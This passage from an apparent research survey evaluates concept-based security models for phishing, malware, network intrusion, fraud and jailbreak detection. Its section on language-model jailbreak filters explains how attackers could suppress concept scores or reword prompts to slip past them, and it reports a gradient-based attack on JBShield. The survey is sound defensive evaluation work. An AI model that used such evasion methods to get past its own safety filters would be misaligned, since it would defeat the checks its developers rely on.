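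This case is constructed, but it weakens the argument that some leakage is harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga, who made that argument and also co-wrote this later paper, had proposed two conditions for leakage to be harmless. The proof shows that corrections can make a model much worse even when the model satisfies one condition exactly and the other almost exactly.

The researchers then trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The training penalised errors that remained after every concept was corrected, and the fully corrected models improved on average. But 91.2% of the correction sequences at some point made the model worse than it was before any correction. Training that also penalised each harmful step reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy on uncorrected photographs.

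These percentages count any rise in average error, however slight. The worst rise averaged 0.0054 before the extra penalty and 0.0004 with it, so most of the harmful stages probably changed few decisions. A small average rise could still mean much larger errors in a few cases. The corrections were also always accurate, but analysts will sometimes make mistakes.

### Corrections on unusual inputs

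A hybrid model can also fail after an analyst has corrected every concept. Suppose the phishing filter adds an unnamed term r to its logit, and r normally lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An email with unusual formatting pushes r to −3. The analyst sets time pressure and attachment request to 1 and operational tone to 0, all correctly:

−2 + 2.0 + 2.5 − 0 + r = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5

The filter delivers the email with a phishing probability of 0.38. Without r, the probability would be 0.92. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues described this problem as leakage poisoning, in which information that bypasses the concepts stays in the model after a correction.

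Researchers added speckled noise to test images and corrected randomly chosen concepts. Once every concept had its true value, standard CBMs were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the image no longer affected the decision. Models with a bypass around the concepts generally did not recover fully. But when the concept list was incomplete, standard CBMs were much less accurate on clean images than models with a bypass.

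The proposed model, MixCEM, reduces the bypass when the encoder's prediction is uncertain. It multiplies the extra information attached to each concept by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H is its uncertainty in bits. The extra information disappears at p = 0.5, where H is 1, but about 92% of it remains at p = 0.99. On noisy animal pictures with few labelled concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than that of an earlier bypass model.

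The method depends on the encoder being uncertain about unusual inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested it on blurred images and changed backgrounds, but not against deliberate attacks. If an attacker made the encoder confidently wrong, most of the bypass would remain in place.

Their study suggests a useful test for any hybrid filter. The evaluator trains a simple predictor on the true concept labels alone, then gives the same corrected concepts to both the predictor and the filter. If the filter is less accurate than the predictor on attacked emails, its bypass is cancelling out some of the benefit of human review.

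### Deferring to analysts who may be wrong

Instead of waiting for an analyst to notice an error, a model can ask about the concepts it is likely to get wrong. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to do this while allowing for human error. If λ is the cost of asking, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the best policy is to ask when

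P(model is wrong) > λ + P(analyst is wrong).

The filter should query the analyst about a concept when the encoder's chance of error exceeds the analyst's by more than λ. Suppose λ is 0.05. If the encoder has a 30% chance of misjudging an attachment request and the analyst has a 10% chance, the filter should query the analyst, because the difference is 0.20. If the chances of misjudging operational tone are 30% for the encoder and 28% for the analyst, the filter should keep its own score, because the difference is only 0.02.

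The benefit depended on how good the simulated experts were. In one test, the concepts could not distinguish some classes of small photographs, such as cats and deer. With no penalty for asking people, the system reached 98.4% accuracy, and the model made 82% of the final decisions. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, accuracy fell to 82.9%. On the bird photographs, the simulated reviewers made concept errors based on real annotators' uncertainty, and asking them about concepts brought no advantage over asking only about the species. The simulation also assumed that the reviewers always knew the species, which favoured asking for it directly.

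Analysts could make fewer mistaken edits if they reviewed only the few concepts the model flags, instead of checking every one. But the model learns from ordinary cases when to flag a concept. If an attack makes the encoder confidently wrong, the model will not flag the error, so analysts should also review a random sample of confident decisions.

### Attacks aimed at the reviewer

None of these studies included an attacker. Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Furby and colleagues showed participants concepts that had been deliberately manipulated, flooded them with cases or tested a dishonest reviewer. Other researchers have tested attacks that falsify a model's concepts, and three experts failed to recognise poisoned training records from the concept labels alone.

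An attacker can get a wrong decision past an analyst by keeping the concepts plausible. In the earlier example, the filter delivered a phishing email even though all three concept scores were on the correct side of 0.5. An interface that shows only "present" or "absent" would display all three concepts correctly, so the analyst would find nothing to fix.

The editing controls that Bogani and colleagues used would not help, because a click could only reverse a concept. Clicking "attachment request" would mark it absent, and a second click would restore its original weak score of 0.55. Analysts therefore also need a way to confirm a concept. Confirming all three concepts would set their scores to 1, 1 and 0, and the filter would block the email.

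An attacker can flood the review queue with more emails than analysts have time to check. Suppose a team can review 400 emails a day and normally receives 300. An attacker sends 2,100 harmless emails worded to make the filter uncertain, along with ten phishing emails that also reach the queue. If the analysts pick emails at random, they will review about 17% of the queue and probably see only one or two of the ten. Releasing unreviewed mail would let the other phishing emails through, while holding it would delay legitimate messages. Grouping near-identical emails and limiting how many each sender can have in the queue would make flooding harder, but an attacker can vary both the text and the sender address.

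An insider can release a phishing email with a single false correction. The log should keep the original score, the new score, and the analyst's identity and stated reason. Random second reviews help against repeated abuse. If a colleague independently checks 5% of edited cases, an insider who releases 40 phishing emails has an 87% chance of having at least one checked. For a single email the chance is 5%, so any edit that releases a blocked message with a high-risk concept should need a second person's approval.

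Editable concepts give insiders this opportunity, and in the phishing study people were no more accurate when they could edit the concepts than when they could only see them. Until a test with analysts shows that editing helps, it is safer to show the concepts, let analysts record their own verdicts, and prevent any one person's edit from releasing a message.

### An experiment with professional analysts

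A useful test would compare the same four levels of support: no model, the label alone, visible concepts and editable concepts. Every group should see the full email, including the sender's address and link destinations, and have its usual investigation tools, because otherwise the experiment would overstate the value of the concepts.

Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 people in each group. At that size, comparing four levels of support would take 340 professional analysts, which few organisations could recruit. Instead, 60 analysts from several organisations could each complete four sessions, one with each level of support. The researchers should vary the order of the levels between analysts and give each analyst different emails in each session.

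A session might contain 300 emails, of which 2% are phishing, though an organisation should use the rate in its own review queue.

| Emails | Number per session | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 279 | Delivered them |
| Legitimate | 15 | Wrongly blocked them |
| Phishing, no attack on the model | 1 | Blocked it, with correct concepts |
| Phishing, concepts attacked | 1 | Blocked it, with false concepts |
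| Phishing, decision attacked | 2 | Delivered them, with plausible concepts |
| Phishing, decision and concepts attacked | 2 | Delivered them, with false concepts |

The filter is right on 281 of the 300 emails, or about 94%. Analysts should know that it makes mistakes but not how many attacks to expect, because people who rarely see an attack may become less watchful.

Each analyst could have 30 seconds per email, or whatever the team normally allows. For the last 60 emails, the limit could drop to 15 seconds without warning, to simulate a flooded queue. One of the four wrongly delivered phishing emails should be among those 60. A session would take about two and a quarter hours, and the whole experiment about 540 hours of analysts' time.

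The main outcome should be the share of wrongly delivered phishing emails that analysts miss. With 60 analysts, each level of support would produce 240 judgements of such emails. The study needs about 219 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 55% versus 68% at the usual 5% significance level. That figure assumes independent judgements, but several will come from the same analyst or concern the same email. The researchers should therefore use a pilot to set the final numbers.

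Analysts' wrong corrections matter as much as their right ones, because the filter is right on most emails. Suppose analysts catch two of the four phishing emails that the filter delivered but overturn 2% of its 281 correct decisions. Each session then stops two attacks and adds five or six errors. The researchers should report these figures separately and agree beforehand how many legitimate emails the organisation is willing to delay for each attack it stops.

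They should also record the analyst's own verdict separately from the verdict the filter recomputes after an edit. These records, together with concept labels from independent annotators, would show whether analysts overlooked wrong concepts, made mistaken edits, or made correct edits that led to worse decisions. The first problem calls for a clearer display, the second for better concept definitions, and the third for a different label predictor.

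Safeguards against insiders need a separate test. The organisers could add 40 improper edits to a copy of the session logs and give the usual second reviewers their normal sample of cases. The organisers would then count how many of the 40 reached a reviewer, how many of those the reviewers recognised, and how many honest edits the reviewers suspected.

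## Results on malware, network, fraud and language-model tasks

Most of the attacks described so far targeted photographs, but researchers have also tried concept-based models on malware, network traffic, card payments and prompts to language models. Many of these models are not CBMs as defined here, and few have been tested against deliberate attacks. The most detailed attack results are for firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras.

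### The firmware experiment

In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) trained a self-explaining network to classify firmware files as benign, malware or "hackware", meaning security tools that antivirus programs may flag although they are not necessarily malicious. Of the 38,887 files in the public dataset, 38,073 (97.9%) are benign, 711 are malware and 103 are hackware. The network reads only the first 1,024 bytes of each file, arranged as a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image.

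The model computes eight concept values for each file and a set of weights that combine them into a score for each class. Nobody named the concepts or labelled any file for them. The researchers omitted the training term that discourages the weights from changing abruptly between similar inputs, so they did not test the full design that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with the same image-processing layers and almost the same number of parameters.

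The white-box attacks could change each byte by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, and PGD takes ten smaller ones. MI-FGSM also takes ten, but each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. Without an attack, the self-explaining network was 99.4% accurate. The table gives the results at the largest permitted change. Similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

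| Attack | Accuracy, self-explaining network | Accuracy, ordinary network | Similarity of concepts before and after | Similarity of ordinary network's internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.4% | 64.8% | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| PGD | 3.1% | 46.0% | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.1% | 44.4% | 0.976 | 0.990 |

The self-explaining network was far easier to fool than the ordinary one, with a gap of 43 points. The size of the gap is uncertain because the result comes from one dataset and one training run, but chance alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

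The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nearly all the files are benign. A program that called every file benign would score 97.9%. An accuracy of 99.4% means about 60 errors on roughly 9,700 test files, only about 200 of which were malware or hackware. If all the errors were on those 200 files, the network missed about 30% of them even without an adversarial attack.

To score as low as 3.1%, the network must have mislabelled at least 96% of the benign files, so the attack mostly caused false alarms on harmless firmware. That could satisfy someone who wanted to make a scanner useless, but a malware author wants malware to pass as benign, and Georgiades and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They say the attacks affected malware and hackware disproportionately, but at the strongest setting the difference cannot have been large, since almost no benign files kept their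 correct label either.

The researchers also did not check whether the altered images were still working programs. They describe the attacks as a test of robustness, not as usable attacks on firmware. Files of this type begin with four fixed identifying bytes, which the attack could change, so many altered files would probably not load. The weakest setting changed byte values by up to half a unit, but files can store only whole byte values.

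### Why a stable explanation can mislead an auditor

Under a PGD attack, the network misclassified nearly every file, but its concept values before and after the attack had a similarity of 0.978. The full explanations, which multiply each concept value by its weight, had a similarity of about 0.957. An auditor comparing the explanations would conclude that little had changed.

Georgiades and colleagues infer that the attacks mainly disturbed how the network combines its concepts and left the concepts themselves intact. Their measurements do not support this well, because the weights that combine the concepts were even more stable than the concepts, at 0.992. The decision depends only on the concepts and the weights, so small changes in them must have been enough to reverse it.

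Cosine similarity makes such movements look harmless because it ignores the size of the values. In the small phishing filter, halving the example message's three scores gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05. The similarity to the original scores is exactly 1, but

−2 + 2.0 × 0.45 + 2.5 × 0.40 − 1.5 × 0.05 = −0.175,

and the filter delivers the message. Even when the overall size stays the same, a similarity of 0.978 allows a change about a fifth as long as the original list of values. Evaluators should therefore report how far the change moved the decision score, and not only how similar the explanations look.

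The stability results also depended on where the researchers measured. When they traced concept contributions back to individual bytes, the self-explaining network's explanations were only moderately stable under FGSM attacks. Explanations from two post hoc methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, were more stable.

In another test, removing the most important concept for each file cut accuracy to 7.9%, while removing the least important one left it at 98.3%. With only the most important concept, the network still scored 98.2%. Georgiades and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts matter to the decision, and the results clearly support that. But 98.2% is barely better than labelling every file benign, and an analyst cannot check whether an unnamed concept was present in a file.

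They suggest flagging files as suspicious when the predicted class changes but the concepts stay stable. This requires an unaltered copy for comparison. A device maker might have the previous firmware version, but a scanner that receives an unknown file has no such copy. They also warn that an adaptive attacker could manipulate the stability measure.

By contrast, *Interpretable adversarial example detection via high-level concept activation vector* reports that small changes to ImageNet photographs caused large changes in the model's concept test results, which let a detector recognise altered pictures with an average accuracy above 95%. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that an attack will leave concepts unchanged, or that it will change them enough to be detected.

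### Readable rules for Windows malware

An ordinary program can check whether a Windows executable has a digital signature, contains debugging information, or has a section that is both writable and executable, so a model does not have to learn these concepts from raw bytes. Tiny changes cannot trick that program the way PGD tricks an image encoder, but a malware author can still change the features themselves.

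Švec, Balogh and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models*, organised such features into an ontology, a formal vocabulary with fixed relations between its terms. They based it on EMBER, a public collection of data about 1.1 million Windows files, of which 400,000 are labelled malicious and 400,000 benign. They kept only features that make sense to an expert. They dropped file size, partly because attackers might exploit a classifier that relied on it. Few of the studies here considered an attacker when choosing concepts.

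A description-logic learner then searches for a definition in this vocabulary that fits the malware and excludes the benign files. A definition might read "has at least two data sections that are executable and have high entropy". High entropy means the bytes look random, as in compressed or encrypted code. Security experts found the learned definitions highly readable, but the definitions were less precise than the best machine-learning tools.

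Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) tried to close that gap on the same collection in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*. A logic explained network uses a neural network to classify a file from named yes-or-no features, and produces rules that describe what the neural network does. In CBM terms, a file reader supplies the hard concept scores and the neural network is the label predictor.

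| Model | Files used | Accuracy | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 800,000 | 95.0% | 4.8% |
| Logic explained network, 1,000 features | 800,000 | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| Logic explained network, 100 features | 800,000 | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| Logic explained network, 10 features | 800,000 | 80.1% | 24.5% |
| Logic explained network, all features | 5,000 | 87% | 13% |
| Most accurate description-logic learner | 5,000 | 72% | 27% |
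| Description-logic learner with fewest false alarms | 5,000 | 62% | 3% |

The figures for the ordinary network come from an earlier paper by other researchers. The accuracy gap is under three points, but at these rates an organisation scanning 100,000 benign files would get about 6,500 false alarms instead of 4,800. The learner with the fewest false alarms caught only 29% of the malware. Anthony and colleagues report that one decision tree performed about as well as their network on 200 selected features, so a neural network may not be necessary for this kind of data.

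Giving the network every available feature lowered its accuracy on the full collection to 87.0%. Anthony and colleagues suspect that converting numeric values into thousands of yes-or-no features added noise.

The rules look sensible. One flags a file that has a high-entropy section, is not a shared library and has no debugging information. A security expert agreed that this fits packed malware, which hides its code by compressing or encrypting it. However, such a rule summarizes the network and is not the network's own calculation. The researchers measured fidelity, the share of files on which the rules and the network agree, but an auditor also needs to know whether they agreed on the particular file in dispute. The most complete set of rules predicted best but was too long for anyone to understand. The researchers' improved method keeps only rules that meet a precision threshold, and it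 gave shorter and more faithful explanations than the standard method.

Anthony and colleagues call their network robust, meaning that it performs well on files it has not seen, but they did not test it against attacks. Each rule fires only if all its conditions hold, so making any one condition false disables the rule. A malware author can add debugging information with almost no effort, while avoiding packed code may expose the program to other scanners. Other rules could still catch the altered file, and so could the network, since it does not follow the short rules exactly. Measuring how much protection remains would require tests on altered malware that still runs.

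### Concepts for detectors of network attacks

In network security, researchers have mainly used concepts to explain existing detectors. In *Validating network attack concepts*, Rejimol Robinson, Prasad and colleagues (2024) worked with KDD Cup 1999, a public dataset of network connections. They built candidate concepts by combining features picked out by two explanation methods, SHAP and CIU, then checked the concepts with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors).

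TCAV needs examples that show a concept and examples that do not. It finds the direction v in the detector's internal representation z that separates the two groups. The concept's score for an attack class is then

share of attack examples for which ∇_z(attack score) · v > 0.

This measure is the share of attacks for which a small step towards the concept would increase the detector's confidence that the input is an attack. The researchers report consistent results and conclude that some feature combinations describe particular attacks accurately.

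The test is partly circular, because explanation methods first choose features that matter to a model, and TCAV then confirms that the resulting concepts matter to a model. This is little evidence of whether an analyst would recognise the concept in the traffic. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Concept activation vectors*, that the direction v can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples to represent the absence of the concept. For "high request rate", using quiet office traffic or a busy web shop as those examples could give different directions and therefore different scores.

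*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete explanation of a detector for denial-of-service attacks. A language model proposed ten concepts, such as "high request rates" and "payload anomalies", after reading background literature, and the researchers made minor adjustments. Labelling was automated. A language model described each traffic sample in words, a second model measured how close the description was to each concept's text, and Agua converted that closeness to low, medium or high. A small network learned to predict these levels from the detector's internal representation, and a linear formula then predicted the detector's output from the levels.

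The resulting substitute model, which has a concept layer, gave the same output as the detector in 99.6% of test cases with one language model and in all of them with another. A decision tree built from raw traffic features agreed in 99.1%, so the concepts made the explanation easier to read but hardly more faithful. Agreement rose much more for software that controls sending rates on a network, from 21.5% with the full tree to more than 93% with concepts.

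As with random concept directions, high agreement does not establish that the scores mean what their names suggest, because the formula has 30 numbers (ten concepts at three levels) from which to predict a yes-or-no answer. Evaluators could check whether the names matter by repeating the test with ten meaningless descriptions. Niedermayer and colleagues also found that these ten concepts cover only a small part of the variation inside the model.

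Patel and colleagues tested whether Agua withstands noise, for example from differences between the language models' answers, but this does not show whether it withstands an attack. The detector still decides which traffic to block. Agua bases its explanations on the detector's internal representation, so traffic that fools the detector may well make Agua's explanation wrong too.

### Payment fraud

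Fraud detection has produced the closest match to a CBM in these fields. Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, describe JOEL, a network in which a layer of named fraud patterns feeds the layer that makes the decision. Both layers are trained together, as in a joint CBM. Fraud analysts helped write the list of patterns. The list groups narrow patterns, such as "malformed address", under broader ones, such as "suspicious billing shipping".

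The data came from an online retailer and covered about 9.3 million payments, roughly 2% of them fraudulent. These were too many to label by hand, so the researchers derived labels from the retailer's existing fraud rules. Specialists supervised 300 links between rules and concepts. For example, if a rule fired because a customer had tried several cards in a week, the payment received the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". Three in-house analysts then labelled 1,561 payments by hand, and training on their labels improved the quality of the explanations by about 13.6%. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021) also uses existing rules to generate noisy concept labels for millions of transactions.

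This method produces concept labels with little effort, but the encoder may learn the old rule instead of the concept. Fraudsters who have already learned to stay below a rule's limit will then escape the concept as well. The rules also covered innocent patterns such as "good customer history" poorly, because they were written to find fraud. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that a network with named concepts does not necessarily base its decisions on what those concepts mean. They compared JOEL with a network that predicts the concepts and the decision in parallel, but neither was tested against attacks.

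The chosen metric is how much fraud the model catches when it wrongly flags 3% of legitimate payments. In the most recent part of the data, about 1.5% of payments were fraudulent. At that rate, a model that caught all 150 frauds in 10,000 payments would also flag about 295 legitimate payments, so about two out of three alerts would be false. Analysts would have many alerts to review, and clear reasons for each one could save them time.

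JOEL's design also lets analysts' feedback update the model while it is in use, but only if the analysts reach a minimum accuracy. This requirement protects against careless analysts, but a dishonest one could meet it by labeling thousands of payments correctly and mislabeling only those of an accomplice.

Two later methods leave the fraud detector as it is and train a separate model to explain it with concepts. For *DiConStruct* (2024), fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions. The researchers used 1,934 of them to train models that estimated concept labels for the rest of the data. *ConceptDistil* (2022) includes figures for how often analysts found each concept in legitimate and in fraudulent orders:

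| Concept | Legitimate orders | Fraudulent orders | Fraudulent ÷ legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good customer history | 27.9% | 14.3% | 0.5 |
| High-speed ordering | 8.5% | 19.8% | 2.3 |
| Suspicious delivery | 20.2% | 31.0% | 1.5 |
| Suspicious device | 8.8% | 20.6% | 2.4 |
| Suspicious email | 18.9% | 30.2% | 1.6 |
| Suspicious items | 17.2% | 22.2% | 1.3 |

These concepts come from experts and are easy to understand, but each is weak evidence. Suppose that 2% of orders are fraudulent and that the concepts occur independently within each group. An order with all five warning signs and no good history would then be about 21 times as common among fraudulent orders as among legitimate ones, but its probability of fraud would still be only about 30%. Particular combinations may be more predictive than this calculation assumes, but a detector that is confident about many individual orders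 is probably using information that these six yes-or-no concepts do not contain. An explanation using only these concepts would omit that information, and a CBM restricted to them would have to be less accurate or leak the extra information through its concept values.

Some concepts are also harder for a fraudster to avoid than others. A fraudster can create a new email address in a minute but still needs somewhere to have the goods delivered.

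### Building a concept layer into a language model

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) applies the bottleneck to language models used as classifiers and as generators. The classifier has the same structure as the phishing filter, with the language model as part of the encoder. A safety filter built this way could score a prompt for concepts such as "asks for instructions" and "describes a weapon".

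A generator is harder to confine to named concepts, because it has to choose each next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Consider the unfinished sentences "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is". Any reasonable list of safety concepts gives both the same scores. A generator that chose its words from those scores alone would have to continue both sentences in the same way. Designers therefore need to add unnamed values u alongside the concepts c:

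next-word scores = W_c c + W_u u.

This model is a hybrid because information can reach the output through u without passing through the named concepts. If an operator sets the score for a harmful concept to 0, the first term changes, but u may still contain the same information and lead the model to produce the same text. Designers can train u so that the named concepts are hard to predict from it, but a weak test could miss concept information that remains in u.

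A language model's concept record is less useful than a classifier's. It can show how much a named concept raised or lowered the chance of a word, but not why the model wrote that word. For safety work, it is simpler to put the bottleneck in a separate filter that only blocks or allows a prompt or answer.

### Concept filters for jailbreaks

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) presents a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The filter is also known as ConceptGuard, but it is unrelated to the poisoning defence of that name. It looks for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

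They applied it to a small, one-billion-parameter model from Meta and trained it on 1,500 harmful prompts. Of 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to be useful. GPT-4.1 helped sort these into 339 that responded to punctuation, common words or stock phrases and 134 that responded to meaningful content. One of the rejected features fired on the word "here" because every prompt began with the same sentence.

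The filter blocks a prompt when enough of the 134 features fire. Aswal and Hudelot tested several rules on 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts, and chose the firing threshold that worked best for each rule.

| Filter | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, an existing safety filter | 39.2% | 0% |
| Any one feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
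| At least eight features fire in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least eight features fire on the same token (a word or part of one) | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The last rule gave the best balance, but it would be unusable on ordinary traffic. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, out of 10,000 prompts it would block 79 harmful ones and 2,138 safe ones. The comparison with Llama Guard is also unfair, because Llama Guard blocked no safe prompts. The researchers could have adjusted Llama Guard to block as many safe prompts as their own filter, then compared how many harmful prompts each blocked. They also appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 500 prompts they used for the final result, which would make the filter look better than it is.

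The model's own baseline refusal rate of 21.6% on harmful test prompts is puzzling, because Aswal and Hudelot say they discarded prompts that did not elicit a harmful answer.

The filter is also less auditable than its name suggests. All 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to "illegal and dangerous activities". Because the rule only counts features, a user might see from its record that eight of them fired on one word, but not whether the filter had detected a request for a weapon or a discussion of crime in a novel. Aswal and Hudelot leave filters for particular categories of harm to future work.

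They report no attack designed to defeat the filter and no test of whether rewording a prompt changes which features fire. Sparse-autoencoder features can serve as an audit record only if they stay reasonably stable across prompts with the same meaning. An evaluator could write ten versions of each prompt, have people confirm that the meaning has not changed, and measure how many features fire in all ten. A second test should search for rewordings that suppress the features while keeping the harmful request.

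*JBShield* (2025) describes a filter with only two concepts, both of which have names. The researchers compute the average internal representation of harmless prompts and of harmful ones, and find a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction. For a new prompt with representation e, the two scores are

s_toxic = cos(e − harmless average, toxic direction)

s_jailbreak = cos(e − harmful average, jailbreak direction).

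The filter flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It is in effect a post-hoc CBM with two concepts and a logical AND as its label predictor. The rule is easy to audit, but an attacker can evade the filter by suppressing either score. A second part of the system alters the language model's internal activity when it detects either concept, so it may still be partly effective against a prompt that suppresses only one. If an attacker could suppress each score in 20% of attempts, independently of the other, 36% of attempts would evade the filter and 4% would evade both parts of the defence.

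*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) presents an attack on this defence and then a rebuilt version of the defence. The attack uses the model's gradients to choose the wording of a prompt. The paper also notes that the jailbreak direction is specific to one family of jailbreaks, so defenders need examples of a family before they can look for it.

### How strong the evidence is

Studies of security models can provide five grades of evidence, each closer to real use than the last. A higher grade does not make up for a missing lower one. For example, a user study without an attacker is not evidence of robustness.

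| Grade | What it requires | Work that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Tests on stored data | Anthony and colleagues; Švec and colleagues; Rejimol Robinson and colleagues; Patel and colleagues; Balayan and colleagues; Aswal and Hudelot |
| Attacked benchmark | Inputs altered to defeat the model under test | Georgiades and colleagues; *Revisiting JBShield* |
| User study | People make decisions with the model's help | The phishing study by Bogani and colleagues |
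| Shadow deployment | The model runs on live data without affecting decisions | None |
| Live use | The model's output affects real decisions | None |

The last two rows are empty because none of the tests described here ran on live data. Companies seldom publish details of their fraud and malware filters, so concept-based systems may be in use without any public results.

JOEL comes closest to a deployment but does not report one. The retailer had a working system of rules, a machine-learning model and human analysts. The paper's "production" results come from stored payments made at least two months after those used to choose the model. Testing on later data is good practice because fraud changes over time, but it cannot show how fraudsters would respond to the new model, which they had never encountered.

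Of the two systems that were attacked, the firmware network had no named concepts and JBShield has only two. None of these studies attacked a security model with a full list of concepts that people had defined and labelled, the kind an organisation would want for its audit records. None of them covers deepfakes or identity checks either. The closest work is the face-verification system that Kumar and colleagues built in 2009.

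## Field trials, monitoring and legal requirements

None of the studies described so far ran a concept-based security model on live data, so an organisation that wants to use one has to gather that evidence itself. For an email filter, it can do so in four stages: a test on stored email that is newer than the training data, a shadow deployment, limited live use and wider use. A failure does more damage at each successive stage, so the organisation should write down in advance what the filter has to achieve to move to the next one.

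At every stage, the trial should compare the CBM with current practice, usually an older filter backed by analysts, and with an ordinary model that has after-the-fact explanations. Without the second comparison, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the bottleneck or just from a newer encoder.

### Common errors in security testing

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three of them in every paper. According to *Intrusion Detection under Incomplete Information* (2026), a survey of systems that detect network attacks, test sets may still ignore the differences in time, device and site that determine how well a detector works in the field.

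Sampling bias arises when the test data differ from the data the system will process in use. For example, if a team takes its phishing emails from a public collection and its legitimate ones from its own mail server, the filter may learn to recognise the server. It would then score very well in tests but protect poorly against phishing.

Another error is to train on data that is more recent than the test data. A random split of a year's email puts some messages from a December campaign into the training data and others into the test data, so the filter is tested on an attack it has already seen. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *TESSERACT* that errors of this kind had inflated results for Android malware detectors. They proposed that all training data should predate all test data, that harmful and harmless examples should come from the same period, and that the test data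 should contain a realistic share of malware.

A CBM adds ways for information from the test period to leak into the model. Analysts may have written the concept list after reading the December emails. A downloaded encoder, or a language model that labelled the concepts, may have learned about the December campaign from public reports. Splitting the emails by date does not solve either problem. The safest test is to freeze the concept list, encoder and label predictor, then evaluate them only on email that arrives afterwards.

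### Why most alerts are false

The third error is to test on far more attacks than the system will meet. Suppose an organisation receives a million emails, of which one in a thousand is phishing. A filter that detects 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email will produce

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true alerts

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alerts.

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts, or about 9%, are real. The same filter looks very different on other mixtures of email:

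| Share of phishing in a million emails | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

A team that can review 400 emails a day would need about 27 working days to go through the 10,940 alerts. Even catching every phishing email would raise the share of real alerts only to 9.1%. To make half the alerts real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.095%. They should therefore set the threshold by the number of alerts analysts can handle and compare how much phishing each model catches within that limit.

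Concept scores may shorten the review of each alert. But even if readable reasons cut the time per alert by a third, the team would still spend about 90% of its review time on legitimate email.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the filter handles 3,000 randomly chosen phishing emails without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. With three failures, the limit would rise to about 0.26%.

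Collecting a sample of 3,000 phishing emails is slow. If one email in a thousand is phishing, the sample has to be drawn from three million emails, and somebody has to identify every phishing email among them, including those that every filter missed.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the sample, but an attacker can change them. Suppose the encoder misreads one unusual phrase that occurs in one phishing email in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of containing it, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in every message. The failure rate against that attacker could be close to 100%, even if the clean record accurately reflects performance on ordinary phishing.

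The team should never combine results from random cases and deliberate attacks into one failure rate. If the filter stops all 3,000 random emails but misses 10 of 20 written by an attack team, the combined failure rate is 0.33%, even though the failure rate against deliberate attacks is 50%.

### The four stages

The numbers in this example trial are invented, for an organisation that receives a million emails a month, including 1,000 phishing emails.

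In the first stage, the team trains both new models on email from January to June, sets their thresholds on July and August, and tests them on September to December. It reports each test month separately because a single average would hide how quickly detection declines. If detection fell from 95% in September to 85% in December, for example, the team would know that it needs to retrain more often than every four months.

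In the shadow deployment, which comes next, both new models receive a copy of all incoming email while the current filter makes every decision. The copies have to come from upstream of the current filter, or the new models will receive only what it let through. This stage also shows whether the encoder keeps up with the traffic, how often it returns "unknown", and whether rerunning stored records reproduces the original decisions.

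Missed phishing is hard to count because it is rare. If the CBM would deliver 989,060 of the million emails, and 50 of those are phishing, only about one delivered email in 20,000 is a miss. A reviewer who read 3,000 delivered emails at random would probably find none. To compare two models, the team needs to read only the emails that one would deliver and the other would block, because the rest do not affect the difference in misses. To estimate the total number of misses, the team can also use user reports, later warnings from other organisations and test emails planted by the attack team.

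The team can compare the explanations during the same period. After the real decision on an email is final, analysts who have not seen the email judge it again with either concept scores or an after-the-fact explanation, assigned at random. Some of the emails should be ones where the evaluators already know what caused the decision, for example because changing only the sender reverses it. The team should measure how often analysts identify that cause, not how much they like the explanation.

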